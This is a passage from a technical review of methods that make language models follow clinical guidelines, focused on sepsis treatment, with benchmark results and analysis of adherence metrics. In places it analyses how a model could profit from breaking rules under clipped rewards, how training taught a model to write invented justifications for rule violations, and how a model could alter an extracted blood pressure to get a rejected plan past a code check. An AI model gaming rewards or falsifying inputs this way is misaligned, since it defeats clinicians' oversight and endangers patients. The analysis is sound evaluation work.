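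The 2026 version uses exceptions derived from data, and these can raise a score instead of removing it. In its example, two diagnosis codes and ongoing dialysis raise the same man's first-day total from 5 to 15, although his measurements haven't changed. His kidney score is already at its maximum of 4, so the drop in urine output can't raise it further, and the answer is again "will not develop sepsis".

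### Rules the model has not practised

*MedGuideX* offers the best evidence on whether training a model on some rules helps it follow others. It converted guideline recommendations into 2,793 small programs, each of which takes a patient's details and returns an action. It then ran the programs on invented patients and had a language model write out the reasoning behind each result. It also created pairs of cases in which changing one detail changes the recommended action. A pair for sepsis might give the patient a mean arterial pressure of 72 mmHg in one case and 58 mmHg in the other.

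On guidelines kept out of training, the model chose the right action in 68.3% of cases, up from 58.7% before training. In pairs of cases where a changed detail called for a different action, it got both right 51% of the time, up from 35%. Training on ordinary questions and answers, without the programs, gave 64.3% and 41%.

Training on some guidelines carries over only partly to others. When two cases fell on opposite sides of a threshold and needed different treatments, the trained model still got at least one of them wrong about half the time on unfamiliar guidelines. Developers who want a model to apply a particular rule almost perfectly should include examples of that rule in its training, with patients on both sides of each threshold.

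### SepsisAgent's three stages

Staniek and colleagues could generate correct answers with a program because SOFA is a calculation, but no program can supply the correct dose of fluid. Wu and colleagues therefore trained SepsisAgent first on what doctors had done and then on results from their patient simulator. The table shows how often, after each stage, its recommendations satisfied the guideline rules and how often they met the separate definitions of extreme underdosing or overdosing.

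| Stage | Training material | Adherence | Extreme doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 78.00% | 2.75% |
| 1 | about 100,000 written analyses of patients | 88.01% | 1.09% |
| 2 | about 1,000 examples of using the simulator | 96.89% | 0.51% |
| 3 | reinforcement learning on about 3,000 simulated courses of treatment | 97.95% | 0.22% |

In stage 1, the model learned to describe a patient's condition, predict whether the patient would die or need a vasopressor, and choose a dose. In stage 2, it learned to use the simulator before prescribing. GPT-4.1 wrote the examples for both stages, each ending with the doctor's recorded dose. Stage 3 dropped the doctors' decisions and rewarded the model based on how its simulated patients fared.

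Most of the gain in adherence came before stage 3, which introduced the penalty for breaking rules. Stages 1 and 2 cut the share of recommendations that broke a rule from 22% to about 3%, and stage 3 cut it to about 2%. The penalty may not have caused that last improvement, because stage 3 also introduced the reward for survival, and Wu and colleagues didn't test the two separately.

The model followed the rules more often than the doctors it was trained to imitate, whose recorded treatments satisfied the rules 94.76% of the time. One possible reason is that a model trained on many doctors' decisions tends towards the typical choice for each kind of patient, and so makes fewer unusual choices.

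It's also unclear whether training taught SepsisAgent the rules themselves or taught it to follow the list of rules in its prompt more closely. The model still receives that list after training, and Wu and colleagues report no adherence rate without it. If the model did learn the rules, it might keep applying an old threshold after a hospital changed it in the prompt.

### Reasons written after the decision

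About 5% of the treatments that doctors recorded for the test patients broke the rules. If the training records are similar, about 5,000 of the 100,000 examples in stage 1 end in a dose that breaks a rule. Wu and colleagues do not describe any filter to remove such examples.

The instructions to GPT-4.1 made this worse. They required it to follow the rules strictly, but also to make its reasoning lead to the doctor's decision and to write as if it had not seen that decision.

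When a patient's MAP was 58 after plenty of fluid, the rule in the prompt required a vasopressor. If the doctor had given none, GPT-4.1 could arrive at the doctor's choice only by ignoring the rule, misapplying it, or finding something in the data that seemed to justify an exception.

The doctor may have had a good reason that isn't in the data. The patient might have refused intensive treatment, or the doctor might have repeated the measurement and found the first reading wrong. GPT-4.1 had no record of either, so it had to construct a reason from data such as heart rate and lactate. SepsisAgent then trained on that invented reason as if it were the basis for the doctor's decision.

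Besides teaching the model an occasional wrong dose, this gives it practice in writing a persuasive case for breaking a rule, using whatever measurements are available. Such a case is harder for a clinician to catch than an unexplained error. Even when the doctor followed the rules, the text presents a reconstruction of the doctor's reasoning as the original. Staniek and colleagues' templates avoid this problem because each sentence reports a step that the program carried out.

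Stage 2 has a similar flaw. GPT-4.1 proposed treatments and read the simulated results, but its final choice had to match the doctor's even if the simulator favoured another dose.

A builder could avoid much of this by checking each recorded decision against the rules before writing the example. Decisions that break a rule could go to a clinician, who would discard the case or record a genuine exception. Doing this for about 5,000 cases would be a lot of work, but checking a sample would at least show whether the doctors were making mistakes or the rules were too crude.

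### What it costs to break a rule

In stage 3, the model gains 15 points if a simulated patient survives and loses 15 if the patient dies. It also loses 10 points if it breaks the guideline rules. Wu and colleagues multiply the total by 0.1 and limit the result to between −2 and 2. Without the smaller rewards at each step, the final reward for survival is 1.5 if the model follows the rules and 0.5 if it breaks them, and the final reward for death is −1.5 or −2, respectively.

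| Simulated course | Points | After scaling and clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Patient survives, rules followed | 15 | 1.5 |
| Patient survives, rule broken | 5 | 0.5 |
| Patient dies, rules followed | −15 | −1.5 |
| Patient dies, rule broken | −25 | −2.0 |

The model scores 0.5 if it breaks a rule and the patient survives, but −1.5 if it follows the rules and the patient dies. The patient's survival can therefore outweigh a broken rule, which a hard constraint would not allow.

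The clipping also reduces the average penalty for breaking the rules with the sickest patients. A violation lowers the score by 1.0 if the patient survives but by only 0.5 if the patient dies, because the score can't go below −2. If a simulated patient is certain to die under the rules, following them scores −1.5. Breaking them, with a chance *q* of survival, scores 0.5*q* − 2(1 − *q*) on average, which is better than −1.5 once *q* exceeds 20%. Without clipping, *q* would have to exceed 33%. For a patient with an even chance of survival under the rules, breaking them scores better on average only if it raises that chance above 80%.

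The rewards at each step can also offset the penalty, because the model receives up to 2 points whenever lactate falls between one decision and the next. If lactate falls from 8 to 2 mmol/L in six equal steps, the model receives about 9 points, nearly enough to offset the penalty for a violation.

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), further limits what the model can learn from the penalty. The model treats the same patient several times, and GRPO reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If all the attempts break a rule, they all lose the same 10 points, so their scores relative to the average don't change, apart from the effects of clipping. The model therefore learns to avoid a violation only when some of its attempts avoid it.

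For some rules, it is defensible to use a penalty that a large enough benefit can outweigh. The early fluid rule comes from a conditional recommendation, and a doctor who expected a large benefit from departing from it would be right to do so. But the doctor would be judging a real patient, while SepsisAgent's training relies on a simulator. The simulator ranks a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived about 80% of the time, and in one printed case it returned an impossible liver enzyme level of −10.7. Some violations that save simulated patients would therefore probably not save real ones.

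Wu and colleagues could have set a larger penalty for breaking a rule. If the penalty were above 30 points, the model would score worse when it broke a rule and the patient survived than when it followed the rules and the patient died. This would train the model to let simulated patients die rather than break a rule, which makes sense only if the rule is right for every patient. SepsisAgent's rules aren't reliable enough to justify such a penalty, given how they depart from the guideline.

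The reward also has no effect on mistakes that the rules don't cover. In Wu and colleagues' printed case, the 76-year-old man has a MAP of 86.5 and a normal lactate of 1.2 at hour 48, but the model still prescribes "very high" fluid, as it did at its first decision, with the explanation that this suits the early phase of treatment. A clinician would ask why a stable patient was still getting so much, but the prescription loses no adherence points because none of the encoded rules sets an upper limit on fluid.

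### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the result

A developer can also reward the model for the reasoning that leads to its answer. Bhatt and Zitnik (2026) did this with cancer guidelines in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*. In their system, GUIDER, the model writes out the sequence of guideline decisions that leads to its answer. A correct answer gets one point, plus a bonus if the sequence resembles sequences based on the guideline. A wrong answer gets nothing, even if the reasoning follows the guideline closely.

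Bhatt and Zitnik make the bonus depend on the answer because, they report, fine-tuning on guideline sequences improves adherence but can make answers less accurate. SepsisAgent shows weak signs of the same problem. In stage 2, its adherence rose by almost nine points, but two of the three estimates of how well patients would do under its treatment fell slightly.

GUIDER also compares the model's reasoning with several plausible sequences, since two doctors can reach the same treatment through different valid reasoning. On MedGUIDE, a set of cancer cases based on guidelines, it scored 82.5 out of 100 for accuracy and 73.5 for adherence. Both scores were about three points higher than those of the best comparable method.

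Under this reward, a model that violates a guideline loses at most a bonus, so the reward is even further from a hard constraint than SepsisAgent's penalty. GUIDER measures resemblance by counting shared words, after removing common words and anything of one or two characters. That removes the 65 from "MAP below 65", the 30 from "30 mL/kg" and the 2 from "lactate above 2". A model that wrote "MAP below 55" would get the same bonus as one that wrote the correct threshold, so anyone adapting the method to sepsis would have to check the numbers separately.

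## Enforcing the rules with separate code

With both prompting and training, the language model applies the rule itself. A builder can instead use ordinary code for that step. The model extracts the facts from the patient's record, the code applies the guideline to them, and the model writes a plan within the resulting limits. In a sepsis system, the model might extract from several pages of notes that the patient has received 2,100 mL of crystalloid so far, has a MAP of 58, and is not on a vasopressor. The code would determine that the vasopressor rule applies, and the model would write the order for norepinephrine and explain it to the clinician.

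### Where the code acts

In one design, the code picks the permitted options before the model chooses. SepsisAgent's grid has 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, five of which contain no vasopressor. For a patient with a MAP of 58 after adequate fluid, the code would offer the model only the 20 that include a vasopressor.

The code can also start from all treatments and block the forbidden ones, such as starches. This has the same effect as picking the permitted options when the model chooses from a fixed grid, but not when it can name any treatment. If a hospital buys a new starch product and nobody updates the lists, the product will get past a list of forbidden fluids but not a list of permitted ones. But a list of permitted treatments can also exclude a good treatment that nobody thought to add, so blocking suits the few treatments that are always wrong.

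Alternatively, the code can check the finished plan and send it back to the model if it breaks a rule. This can catch problems in the plan as a whole, such as two fluid orders that are each acceptable but exceed a limit together. The plan has to be in a form that a program can read, unlike a sentence such as "start norepinephrine if the pressure stays low". The code also has to stop after a few attempts and call a clinician. If the same model extracts the facts and writes the plan, the builder should lock the facts before the first attempt. Otherwise, the model could get a rejected plan accepted by changing the reported MAP to 66.

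### Arden Syntax and PROforma

Programmers were writing clinical rules as code long before language models existed. The position paper *What Role Can Process Mining Play in Recurrent Clinical Guidelines Issues?* dates the first attempts to the early 1980s and describes a wave of specialised programming languages from the late 1990s onwards.

One of the best known, Arden Syntax, came out of a project that Columbia-Presbyterian Medical Center in New York and IBM ran from 1989 to 1993. Its unit, the medical logic module, holds the logic for a single decision. *Knowledge-Based Query Construction Using the CDSS Knowledge Base for Efficient Evidence Retrieval* lists the module's working parts as data, evoke, logic and action. In a vasopressor module, "evoke" would run the module whenever a new blood pressure reading arrives, "data" would fetch the MAP and the fluid total, "logic" would compare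 them with the thresholds, and "action" would send the doctor a message.

Each hospital has to connect an Arden Syntax rule to its own data, a weakness that also affects today's systems. Hospitals store their measurements differently, so the programmer has to write the local instructions for finding the MAP inside the module, between curly braces. *Retrospective checking of compliance with practice guidelines for acute stroke care* calls this the "curly braces problem". Two hospitals can share the rule, but a mistake in the local instructions makes a correct rule give wrong answers.

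PROforma, another of these languages, describes care that unfolds over time. *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* explains that the PROforma engine tracks which tasks staff have done, which remain, and the current value of each data item. The engine can also weigh arguments for and against competing options, and it treats obtaining information as a task, according to *Rapid translation of clinical guidelines into executable knowledge*, which applied PROforma to COVID-19. Sepsis rules need these features because the vasopressor rule depends on whether the patient has already had fluid, and the right next step is sometimes to measure blood pressure again.

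These older systems worked from structured data, so they couldn't use a fact that a doctor had recorded only in a note. A language model can extract such facts, but the rules then depend on what it extracts, and it can make mistakes.

### How MedDEx works

In October 2026, Lu and colleagues presented MedDEx (Medical Decision Execution), which divides the work this way. Its lung-cancer code is the program described earlier that beat every prompt in their comparison.

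For each guideline, MedDEx has a "rule pack" with three parts: a list of conditions to look up, formulas for values that the code calculates, and a decision graph, which is a flowchart that a program can run. The language model first reads the patient's record and fills in the conditions, choosing each answer from a fixed set. The code then calculates the remaining values and follows the graph to an endpoint, which lists the decisions that the guideline permits. Finally, the model writes the answer from the patient's facts and the guideline text for those decisions.

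Lu and colleagues follow one patient through all three steps. From the patient's record, the model extracted a 1.8 cm lung cancer that surgeons had already removed, cancer in one of two nearby lymph nodes, and a mutation in the EGFR gene. The code calculated the stage as T1bN1M0, where T describes the tumour, N the lymph nodes and M any distant spread. Because the cancer hadn't spread to distant sites and surgery was complete, the graph led to treatment after surgery. The model then recommended osimertinib, a drug that targets EGFR mutations, for at least three years, as the patient's clinician had.

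MedDEx selects the permitted options before the model writes the plan, and Lu and colleagues describe no program that checks the finished plan. The code therefore guarantees which guideline section the model receives, but not that the model follows it. The model also affects the second stage, because it judges whether a clinical condition holds and can choose when several decisions remain open.

Two AI models, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the code for the rule packs. Lu and colleagues ran structural checks and example tests, compared the code with the source guidelines, reviewed it themselves, and froze it before the evaluation. They say this isn't independent clinical validation. The checks could all miss a misreading of the guidelines that the AI models and the reviewers shared.

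### Three benchmarks and what they test

Lu and colleagues tested MedDEx on three benchmarks. The table compares Qwen3-8B, a small language model, with and without MedDEx.

| Benchmark | Cases | Measure | Model alone | With MedDEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGUIDE | 7,747 invented cancer questions | correct option chosen | 68.77% | 69.70% |
| MEGA-CDP | 7,458 invented cases from 440 guidelines | agreement with the reference conclusion, out of 100 | 83.17 | 96.29 |
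| LungCURE (English) | 1,000 real lung-cancer patients | exact cancer stage | 3.40% | 31.90% |

MEGA-CDP comes from Chen and colleagues' pathway study, described earlier. The agreement figure is the average grade that a language model used as a judge gave the conclusions, so 96.29 doesn't mean that 96% of them were right. Partial credit may also help explain why the model alone scores so much higher here than in Chen and colleagues' accuracy figures.

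The improvement is large, but the benchmark suits this method unusually well. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 turn each guideline into a tree of yes-or-no questions and then write a patient for each route through the tree. Lu and colleagues compiled their code from the same trees. The score therefore measures how reliably a system follows the tree, not whether the tree matches the guideline. If GPT-5.2 had turned "adequate fluid" into 20 mL/kg, the patient's description, the reference answer and the code would all use 20 mL/kg, and the score would stay high.

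Chen and colleagues checked for errors of this kind in material from 500 sampled guidelines. A language model and human reviewers found problems in fewer than 0.5% of the pathways and fewer than 1% of the patient descriptions. But the descriptions are easy to read because GPT-5.2 was instructed to cover every step on the route and add nothing else, whereas hospital records contain old readings, copied notes and contradictions.

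*MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is a multiple-choice test based on 55 decision trees from US cancer guidelines. Language models invented patients for the trees, and the endpoints of each tree served as the answer options. Lu and colleagues attribute the small gain from adding code on this test to cases where the code leaves several options open and the model has to choose. The questions may also limit what code can add. In the sample question that Li and colleagues print, the plan is to start six cycles of arsenic trioxide as consolidation therapy, and the model has to pick the consolidation therapy that should come next. The correct answer is arsenic trioxide, which a model can find without using the tree.

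LungCURE is the hardest of the three and the closest to practice, and the only one that compares a system with clinicians' own decisions instead of a guideline endpoint. Its cases come from more than ten Chinese hospitals, and senior clinicians supplied the reference stages and treatment plans (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Multimodal Real-World Clinical Reasoning for Precision Lung Cancer Diagnosis and Treatment*). With the correct stage supplied, MedDEx agreed best with the clinicians' plans in five of six combinations of model and language. The exception was Qwen3-8B in Chinese, where MedDEx scored 60.9 and LCAgent, Hao and colleagues' own system, scored 65.6. LCAgent also uses fixed rules to choose the guideline section.

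MedDEx needs far less computing than systems in which several copies of a model discuss each case. On MedGUIDE, it averaged 2.0 model calls and about a second per case, while MedAgents, one of those systems, needed 20.7 calls and about two and a half minutes and was no more accurate. A single call to the model used even less computing than MedDEx and was only about one point less accurate. The benefit of the code is clearer on MEGA-CDP, where MedDEx took 15 seconds per case and the model alone took about 50.

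### Removing one part at a time

Lu and colleagues also tested MedDEx with parts removed, using Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, on the English LungCURE cases. When the model, rather than the code, chose the treatment scenario, agreement with the clinicians' plans fell by 4.7 points if the system was given the correct stage and by 3.2 points if it had to work out the stage itself.

In another test, they left the code that chooses the scenario unchanged and made its inputs progressively worse. The table shows how often the code still chose the scenario that matched the clinician's plan.

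| Input to the code | Matching scenario |
|---|---|
| Full MedDEx | 67.0% |
| Stage calculator removed | 65.3% |
| Separate model call for staging also removed | 54.5% |
| Structured facts also replaced with a free-text summary | 24.7% |

The same rules therefore gave very different results depending on how the facts were supplied. A hospital that wrote excellent rules but fed them a model's free-text summary could do worse than one that put the rules in a prompt.

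Removing the stage calculator cut exact staging from 26.9% to 8.1%, but agreement with the clinicians' full plans fell by only 1.3 points. This is probably because the scenario rules use only broad categories: whether the cancer has spread, whether certain lymph nodes are involved, and whether the tumour is in one of the two highest T categories. If the system calls a T1b tumour T1c, it gets the stage wrong but can still choose the right treatment. In sepsis, misreading a MAP of 52 as 58 wouldn't affect the vasopressor rule, but misreading 63 as 66 would stop the rule from applying.

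The calculator also produced better explanations. An LLM judge scored the reasoning at 70.8 out of 100 when the system explained the stage by listing the rule that set each category, and at 46.5 when the model explained the same stages in its own words.

### Why exact staging stayed near 30%

With Qwen3-8B, MedDEx got the exact stage right for 30.3% of patients in Chinese and 31.9% in English. Its calculator follows the standard staging rules, so most of the errors probably came from the facts the model extracted.

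LungCURE counts a stage as correct only if T, N and M all match. In the English test with Qwen2.5-7B, MedDEx got T right for 52.5% of patients, N for 70.8% and M for 67.4%. If these errors were independent, all three would be right for about 25% of patients (0.525 × 0.708 × 0.674), close to the actual 26.9%. Adding more staging rules would do little to correct a patient's stage if the model had misread the tumour size.

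Using a model that reads more accurately does improve the result. On a sample of the same benchmark, Hao and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B, a model about 50 times larger, got 61.5% of stages right on its own and up to 74.7% with LCAgent, which extracts the evidence for T, N and M separately and combines the results with fixed rules. But large, well-regarded models don't always read accurately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone got only between 25% and 28% of stages right.

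Missing facts are a separate problem. MedDEx's lung-cancer rules run in a fixed order and end in default branches. For cancer that has spread, they check first for a treatable mutation and later default to treatment for patients without one. A patient whose gene test isn't back yet would therefore seem to get the same scenario as one who tested negative. The model can record the mutation as unknown, so the final text may mention that it's unknown, but Lu and colleagues didn't test a version that stops to ask for the missing result.

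### VerClin's graded triggers and exclusions

In November, Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026) presented VerClin in *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints*. VerClin handles missing facts more carefully. Its code marks every condition as confirmed, contradicted, both (when the record conflicts with itself) or unknown. Gupta and colleagues had called for this distinction between "absent" and "unknown" after their work on English guidelines.

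A language model drafts VerClin's rules from guideline text and sorts the triggers for each guideline into strong, moderate and weak. It also writes hard exclusions, which switch a guideline off even when a trigger is present. In an invented example, a man with chest tightness has a normal heart test and a sore calf after a 13-hour flight. These signs are weak evidence of a blood clot in the lung, but a clot could kill him, so VerClin should still raise the possibility.

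To put such warnings near the top, VerClin adds two ranks and presents the lowest totals first. Priority runs from 0 for critical guidance to 3 for low priority, and trigger strength from 0 for strong to 2 for weak. Critical guidance with a weak trigger scores 2, ahead of low-priority guidance with a strong trigger, which scores 3. (Fan and colleagues add 1 to every total, which doesn't change the order.)

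When a guideline excludes patients with heart failure, VerClin leaves it unresolved if the record shows both heart failure and no heart failure, but still applies it if the record doesn't mention heart failure. Applying it may be reasonable for advice to consider fluid, but a treatment system should ask about a patient's allergies before recommending a drug that can kill people with a particular allergy.

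The code also depends heavily on the language model. When the code can't determine whether a condition that matters is met, it prompts a model to judge the condition from quoted evidence, then runs the rules again. Without this step, VerClin's score fell by 8.65 points on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 clinical conversations graded against written criteria, and many guidelines stayed unresolved.

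The guidelines that pass go to models given the roles of different specialists, which can discard any they classify as irrelevant. GPT-5.2 then writes the answer. The table compares VerClin with GPT-5.2 on its own and with GPT-5.2 given the five most relevant guideline passages.

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with five passages | VerClin |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 37.6 | 45.7 | 50.4 |
| HealthBench Professional | 41.2 | 69.9 | 74.4 |
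| Reasoning and safety questions from LLMEval-Med | 79.6 | 90.5 | 90.5 |

Most of VerClin's gain over GPT-5.2 came from giving the model the guidance. The rest of the system added between zero and five points. The guidance came from the benchmarks' own grading material, not from published clinical guidelines. Fan and colleagues say they left out the test set, but their analysis also refers to guidance written for the case in question, so it isn't clear how well they kept the guidance separate from the test set. They also corrected the rules using failures on the same benchmarks they later reported results on, and they acknowledge that the results don't show how VerClin would do on new material.

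These scores also measure the overall quality of the answers, not whether GPT-5.2 followed the exclusions. An exclusion keeps guidance out of the text that GPT-5.2 receives, but GPT-5.2 could still recommend the excluded treatment from its general knowledge. Fan and colleagues state that no program checks the answer or sends it back. VerClin and MedDEx therefore don't show how often a model repairs a plan that code has rejected.

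### A correct rule and an old blood pressure

Suppose a 50-year-old patient with sepsis weighs 70 kg and has had 2,100 mL of crystalloid, which is 30 mL/kg. At 14:10 a doctor writes "MAP 72 after second litre". At 15:50 the monitor shows that the pressure has dropped to 58. The patient is not on a vasopressor.

At 16:00 the language model reads the record, takes a MAP of 72 from the doctor's note, and passes it to the code. The rule requires the plan to include norepinephrine if MAP is below 65 after 30 mL/kg of fluid. At 72 the rule doesn't apply, so the model recommends a little more fluid and no vasopressor. The code applies the rule correctly to the value it receives, but the patient's actual MAP is below 65, so the plan omits a drug that the rule requires.

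Running the code at a different stage wouldn't help, because it would still use the blood pressure of 72. Code that picks the permitted options would leave all 25 available, code that blocks forbidden options would block nothing, and a check on the finished plan would approve it. The value would pass a format check too, since 72 is a plausible blood pressure. The opposite mistake could also do harm. If the model passed on an old 58 when the pressure had recovered to 72, the code would require a vasopressor for a patient who might not need one, and the model couldn't choose a plan without it.

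The code guarantees only that the plan satisfies the rule as written for the values the code received. It can't tell whether a value is current, whether the rule matches the guideline, or whether the patient has a problem that no rule mentions. The code can also log each step, so a reviewer who compared the stored 72 with the monitor would quickly see that the model made the mistake when reading the patient's record, and that rewriting the rule wouldn't fix it.

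The 30-minute limit on the age of a reading, suggested earlier for a norepinephrine rule, would catch the error if the code received the time along with the value. But a model that copies the wrong reading can also copy the wrong time. It would be safer for the code to take the MAP directly from the monitor. The code would then not use a reading from a note written two hours earlier, though a faulty sensor could still give it a wrong value.

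Some facts appear only in the notes, such as fluid given in the ambulance, a history of heart failure or a patient's refusal of intensive treatment. The model or a clinician still has to find these. Many of them determine whether an exception applies, so code that enforces the main rule perfectly can still miss patients who should be exempt.

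## Measuring whether the model obeys

An adherence rate is the share of a model's recommendations that satisfy the encoded rules. Two teams can score the same recommendations and get very different rates if one divides by all the recommendations and the other divides only by those where a rule applied. The rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluators state which denominator they used.

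### Counting the steps where a rule applies

Suppose a model makes 1,000 treatment decisions, and a rule requires a vasopressor when blood pressure is low after fluid. The rule applies to 100 of the decisions, and the model recommends a vasopressor in 60 of those. It can't break the rule in the other 900, so it satisfies the rule in 960 of the 1,000 decisions, or 96%, but in only 60% of the decisions where the rule applies.

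| What the model does | Score over all 1,000 steps | Score over the 100 steps where the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| Never recommends a vasopressor | 90% | 0% |
| Recommends one at 60 of the 100 steps | 96% | 60% |
| Always recommends one | 100% | 100% |

The model in the last row always recommends a vasopressor, so it never breaks this rule, but it recommends the drug at 900 steps where the rule doesn't call for it. The narrower denominator therefore isn't enough by itself, and an evaluation should also report how often the model takes the required action when the trigger is absent.

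Including the 900 steps that didn't test the rule also makes the result look more precise than it is. The 95% confidence interval is about 95% to 97% for 960 successes in all 1,000 steps, but about 50% to 69% for 60 successes in the 100 steps that did test the rule.

The rate at which a model follows a rule should include only the steps where the rule's trigger is present and no stated exception applies. Steps where missing data leave the trigger unknown should be counted separately, because scoring them as successes would give a system a higher score for having poor data.

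Each rule also needs its own compliance rate. SepsisAgent's early fluid rule can apply only at the first of about 12 decisions in an episode. A model that ignored this rule for every patient but followed all the others would still comply at about 92% of steps.

Compliance is harder to measure with simulated patients because a model's earlier choices affect how often a rule is triggered. If a model starts vasopressors early, its patients will have fewer low blood pressures later, so the vasopressor rule will apply less often. Evaluators can avoid this problem by scoring every model on the same recorded patient conditions, or they can at least report how many triggers occurred for each model.

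### What SepsisAgent's 97.95% could mean

Wu and colleagues define adherence as whether recommended actions satisfy the guideline constraints they used. They don't give a rate for each rule or state a denominator, so SepsisAgent's 97.95% adherence rate could cover all steps or only the steps where a rule applied.

The paper's other results set a lower limit on SepsisAgent's adherence at steps where a rule applied, if the score's denominator was all steps. Before training, the underlying model scored 78.00%, so it broke a rule at 22% of steps, and some rule must have applied to at least that share. SepsisAgent broke a rule at 2.05% of steps, which is at most 9.3% of the steps where a rule applied (2.05 ÷ 22). Its adherence at those steps would then be at least 90.7%.

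By the same calculation, the doctors' recorded treatments, which scored 94.76%, could have followed the rules as little as 76% of the time when a rule applied. Both estimates assume that every model was tested on the same patient conditions and that only those conditions determined whether a rule applied. They also combine all the rules, so SepsisAgent could still do much worse than 90.7% on a rule that rarely applies.

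### From decisions to patients

A rate per decision is a poor measure of how many patients experience a violation. If SepsisAgent follows the rules at 97.95% of steps and its errors are independent, the chance that a patient gets through 12 steps without a violation is 0.9795^12, or about 78%. About 22% of patients would experience at least one.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a patient's condition often changes little from one step to the next, so the model may repeat its mistake. The same violation rate could affect anywhere from about 2% of patients, if the model broke a rule at every step for a few patients and never for anyone else, to about 25% (12 × 2.05%), if no patient had more than one violation.

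Wu and colleagues provide some evidence on clustering for one type of error, extreme overdosing of vasopressors. They had four people trained in emergency medicine, two of them doctors, check the overdoses that the safety measure had identified in 241 episodes. The table compares the share of patients affected with the share expected if errors were independent.

| Model | Steps with an extreme overdose | Patients expected to have one, over 12 steps | Patients who had one |
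|---|---|---|---|
| o3 with simulator | 1.72% | 19% | 7.1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash with simulator | 2.60% | 27% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with simulator | 2.87% | 29% | 10.3% |
| SepsisAgent | 0.14% | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The comparison is rough. The rates per step come from all 725 test episodes, and the experts may have rejected some of the overdoses they checked. The paper's labels also don't make entirely clear which versions of the general-purpose models the experts reviewed. The table assumes they reviewed the versions without guideline rules in the prompt, because o3 with the rules overdosed at only 0.24% of steps, too few to affect 7.1% of patients.

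For the three general-purpose models, the errors seem to have been concentrated in fewer patients than they would be if errors occurred independently. If SepsisAgent's rule violations cluster in the same way, fewer than 22% of its patients would have one, but those patients would tend to have several. Repeated violations may matter more medically, since a patient can recover more easily from four hours without a vasopressor than from two days without one. An evaluation should report the rate per step, the share of patients with any violation, and the longest run of violations in one patient.

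### Extreme doses

Besides adherence, Wu and colleagues count the extreme doses mentioned earlier. Underdosing means a MAP below 55 with no vasopressor and at most "low" fluid. Overdosing means a MAP above 95 with a "very high" vasopressor dose, the only level above "high". The paper's text describes this as "a high vasopressor dose", but the formula excludes a patient with a MAP of 100 on a "high" dose.

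Wu and colleagues credit the approach to *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, a 2022 case study of the AI Clinician by Festor and colleagues. These measures have an advantage over the adherence rate because Wu and colleagues never used them in training, so training did not directly reward SepsisAgent for satisfying them.

The definitions of underdosing and extreme underdosing are more lenient than the adherence measure in most situations, although Wu and colleagues call them stricter. A model that gives no vasopressor to a patient with a MAP of 60 after plenty of fluid breaks the listed guideline rule, but this doesn't count as underdosing. If MAP is 45, recommending "medium" fluid and no vasopressor doesn't count as extreme underdosing, even if the patient has already had four litres. Neither definition covers too much fluid, so the stable man whom SepsisAgent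 was still giving "very high" fluid at hour 48 doesn't count either.

Because the definitions describe rare situations, the rates rest on few decisions. The 725 test episodes contain roughly 8,400 steps. If all of them are in the denominator, the percentages correspond to about these numbers of recommendations:

| | Extreme underdosing | Extreme overdosing |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.35%, about 29 | 0.19%, about 16 |
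| SepsisAgent | 0.08%, about 7 | 0.14%, about 12 |

The difference in underdosing is large enough to take seriously, but the difference in overdosing is only about four recommendations and could easily be chance. Knowing how many steps had a MAP below 55 would also help. If there were 150, the doctors' 29 cases would mean that they underdosed patients at about one in five of the most dangerous readings.

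### Why estimated policy value is a different measure

The headline results for SepsisAgent also include estimates of policy value, the average reward per patient if the model chose the treatments. In sepsis research, the reward usually depends mostly on survival. The model has never treated patients, so Wu and colleagues use off-policy evaluation, which estimates the value from old records.

One common estimate, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the model would have done. If doctors chose a treatment 20% of the time in some situation and the model would choose it 40% of the time, a step where the patient received that treatment gets a ratio of 2. The method multiplies the ratios over the whole episode and weights the patient's outcome by the product.

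Over 12 steps, a ratio of 2 at each step gives a weight of 4,096, and a ratio of one half gives 1/4,096, so a few patients can determine most of the estimate. A doubly robust estimate combines the weights with a learned prediction of the reward from each treatment, so it also depends on the quality of that prediction.

Neither calculation checks whether the model follows a guideline rule. The table shows that the estimates have little to do with adherence. WD3QNE is an earlier reinforcement learning program for sepsis.

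| Source of treatments | Adherence | Doubly robust estimate | Weighted importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 94.76% | 5.06 | 5.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.80% | 8.63 | 10.25 |
| WD3QNE | 87.60% | 8.72 | 12.07 |
| Gemini-3-Flash with simulator and rules | 95.16% | 4.49 | 7.78 |
| SepsisAgent | 97.95% | 10.01 | 11.14 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 broke the rules more than three times as often as the doctors did, yet its estimated value is much higher than theirs. Gemini-3-Flash followed the rules slightly more often than the doctors did, and its patients would do better than the doctors' patients by one of the two estimates and worse by the other.

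The estimates are also uncertain as measures of benefit. Even for the doctors, whose treatments and outcomes are in the records, a third method gives 10.82, about twice the 5.27 in the table, probably because the two methods average rewards differently when some patients have longer episodes than others. A high policy value can't show that a model obeyed a rule, though it might be a reason to question the rule if better evidence supported that value.

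### When a language model grades the answers

SepsisAgent picks a cell from a grid, so ordinary code can check its answers. Many models give advice as free text, which evaluators often check with an LLM judge, a second language model that classifies whether the answer follows a recommendation.

The largest such test is CPGBench, the March 2026 benchmark described in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. It draws on 3,418 guideline documents, published between 2015 and August 2025, from nine countries and regions and two international organisations. GPT-4o extracted 32,155 recommendations from these documents, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote a conversation between a patient and a doctor for each one.

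The adherence test cut off each conversation just before the doctor applied the recommendation. The tested model had to write the next reply without being told to follow a guideline. GPT-4o then judged, yes or no, whether the reply contained the recommendation. Every conversation is meant to call for one particular recommendation, which solves the problem of choosing a denominator for the adherence rate.

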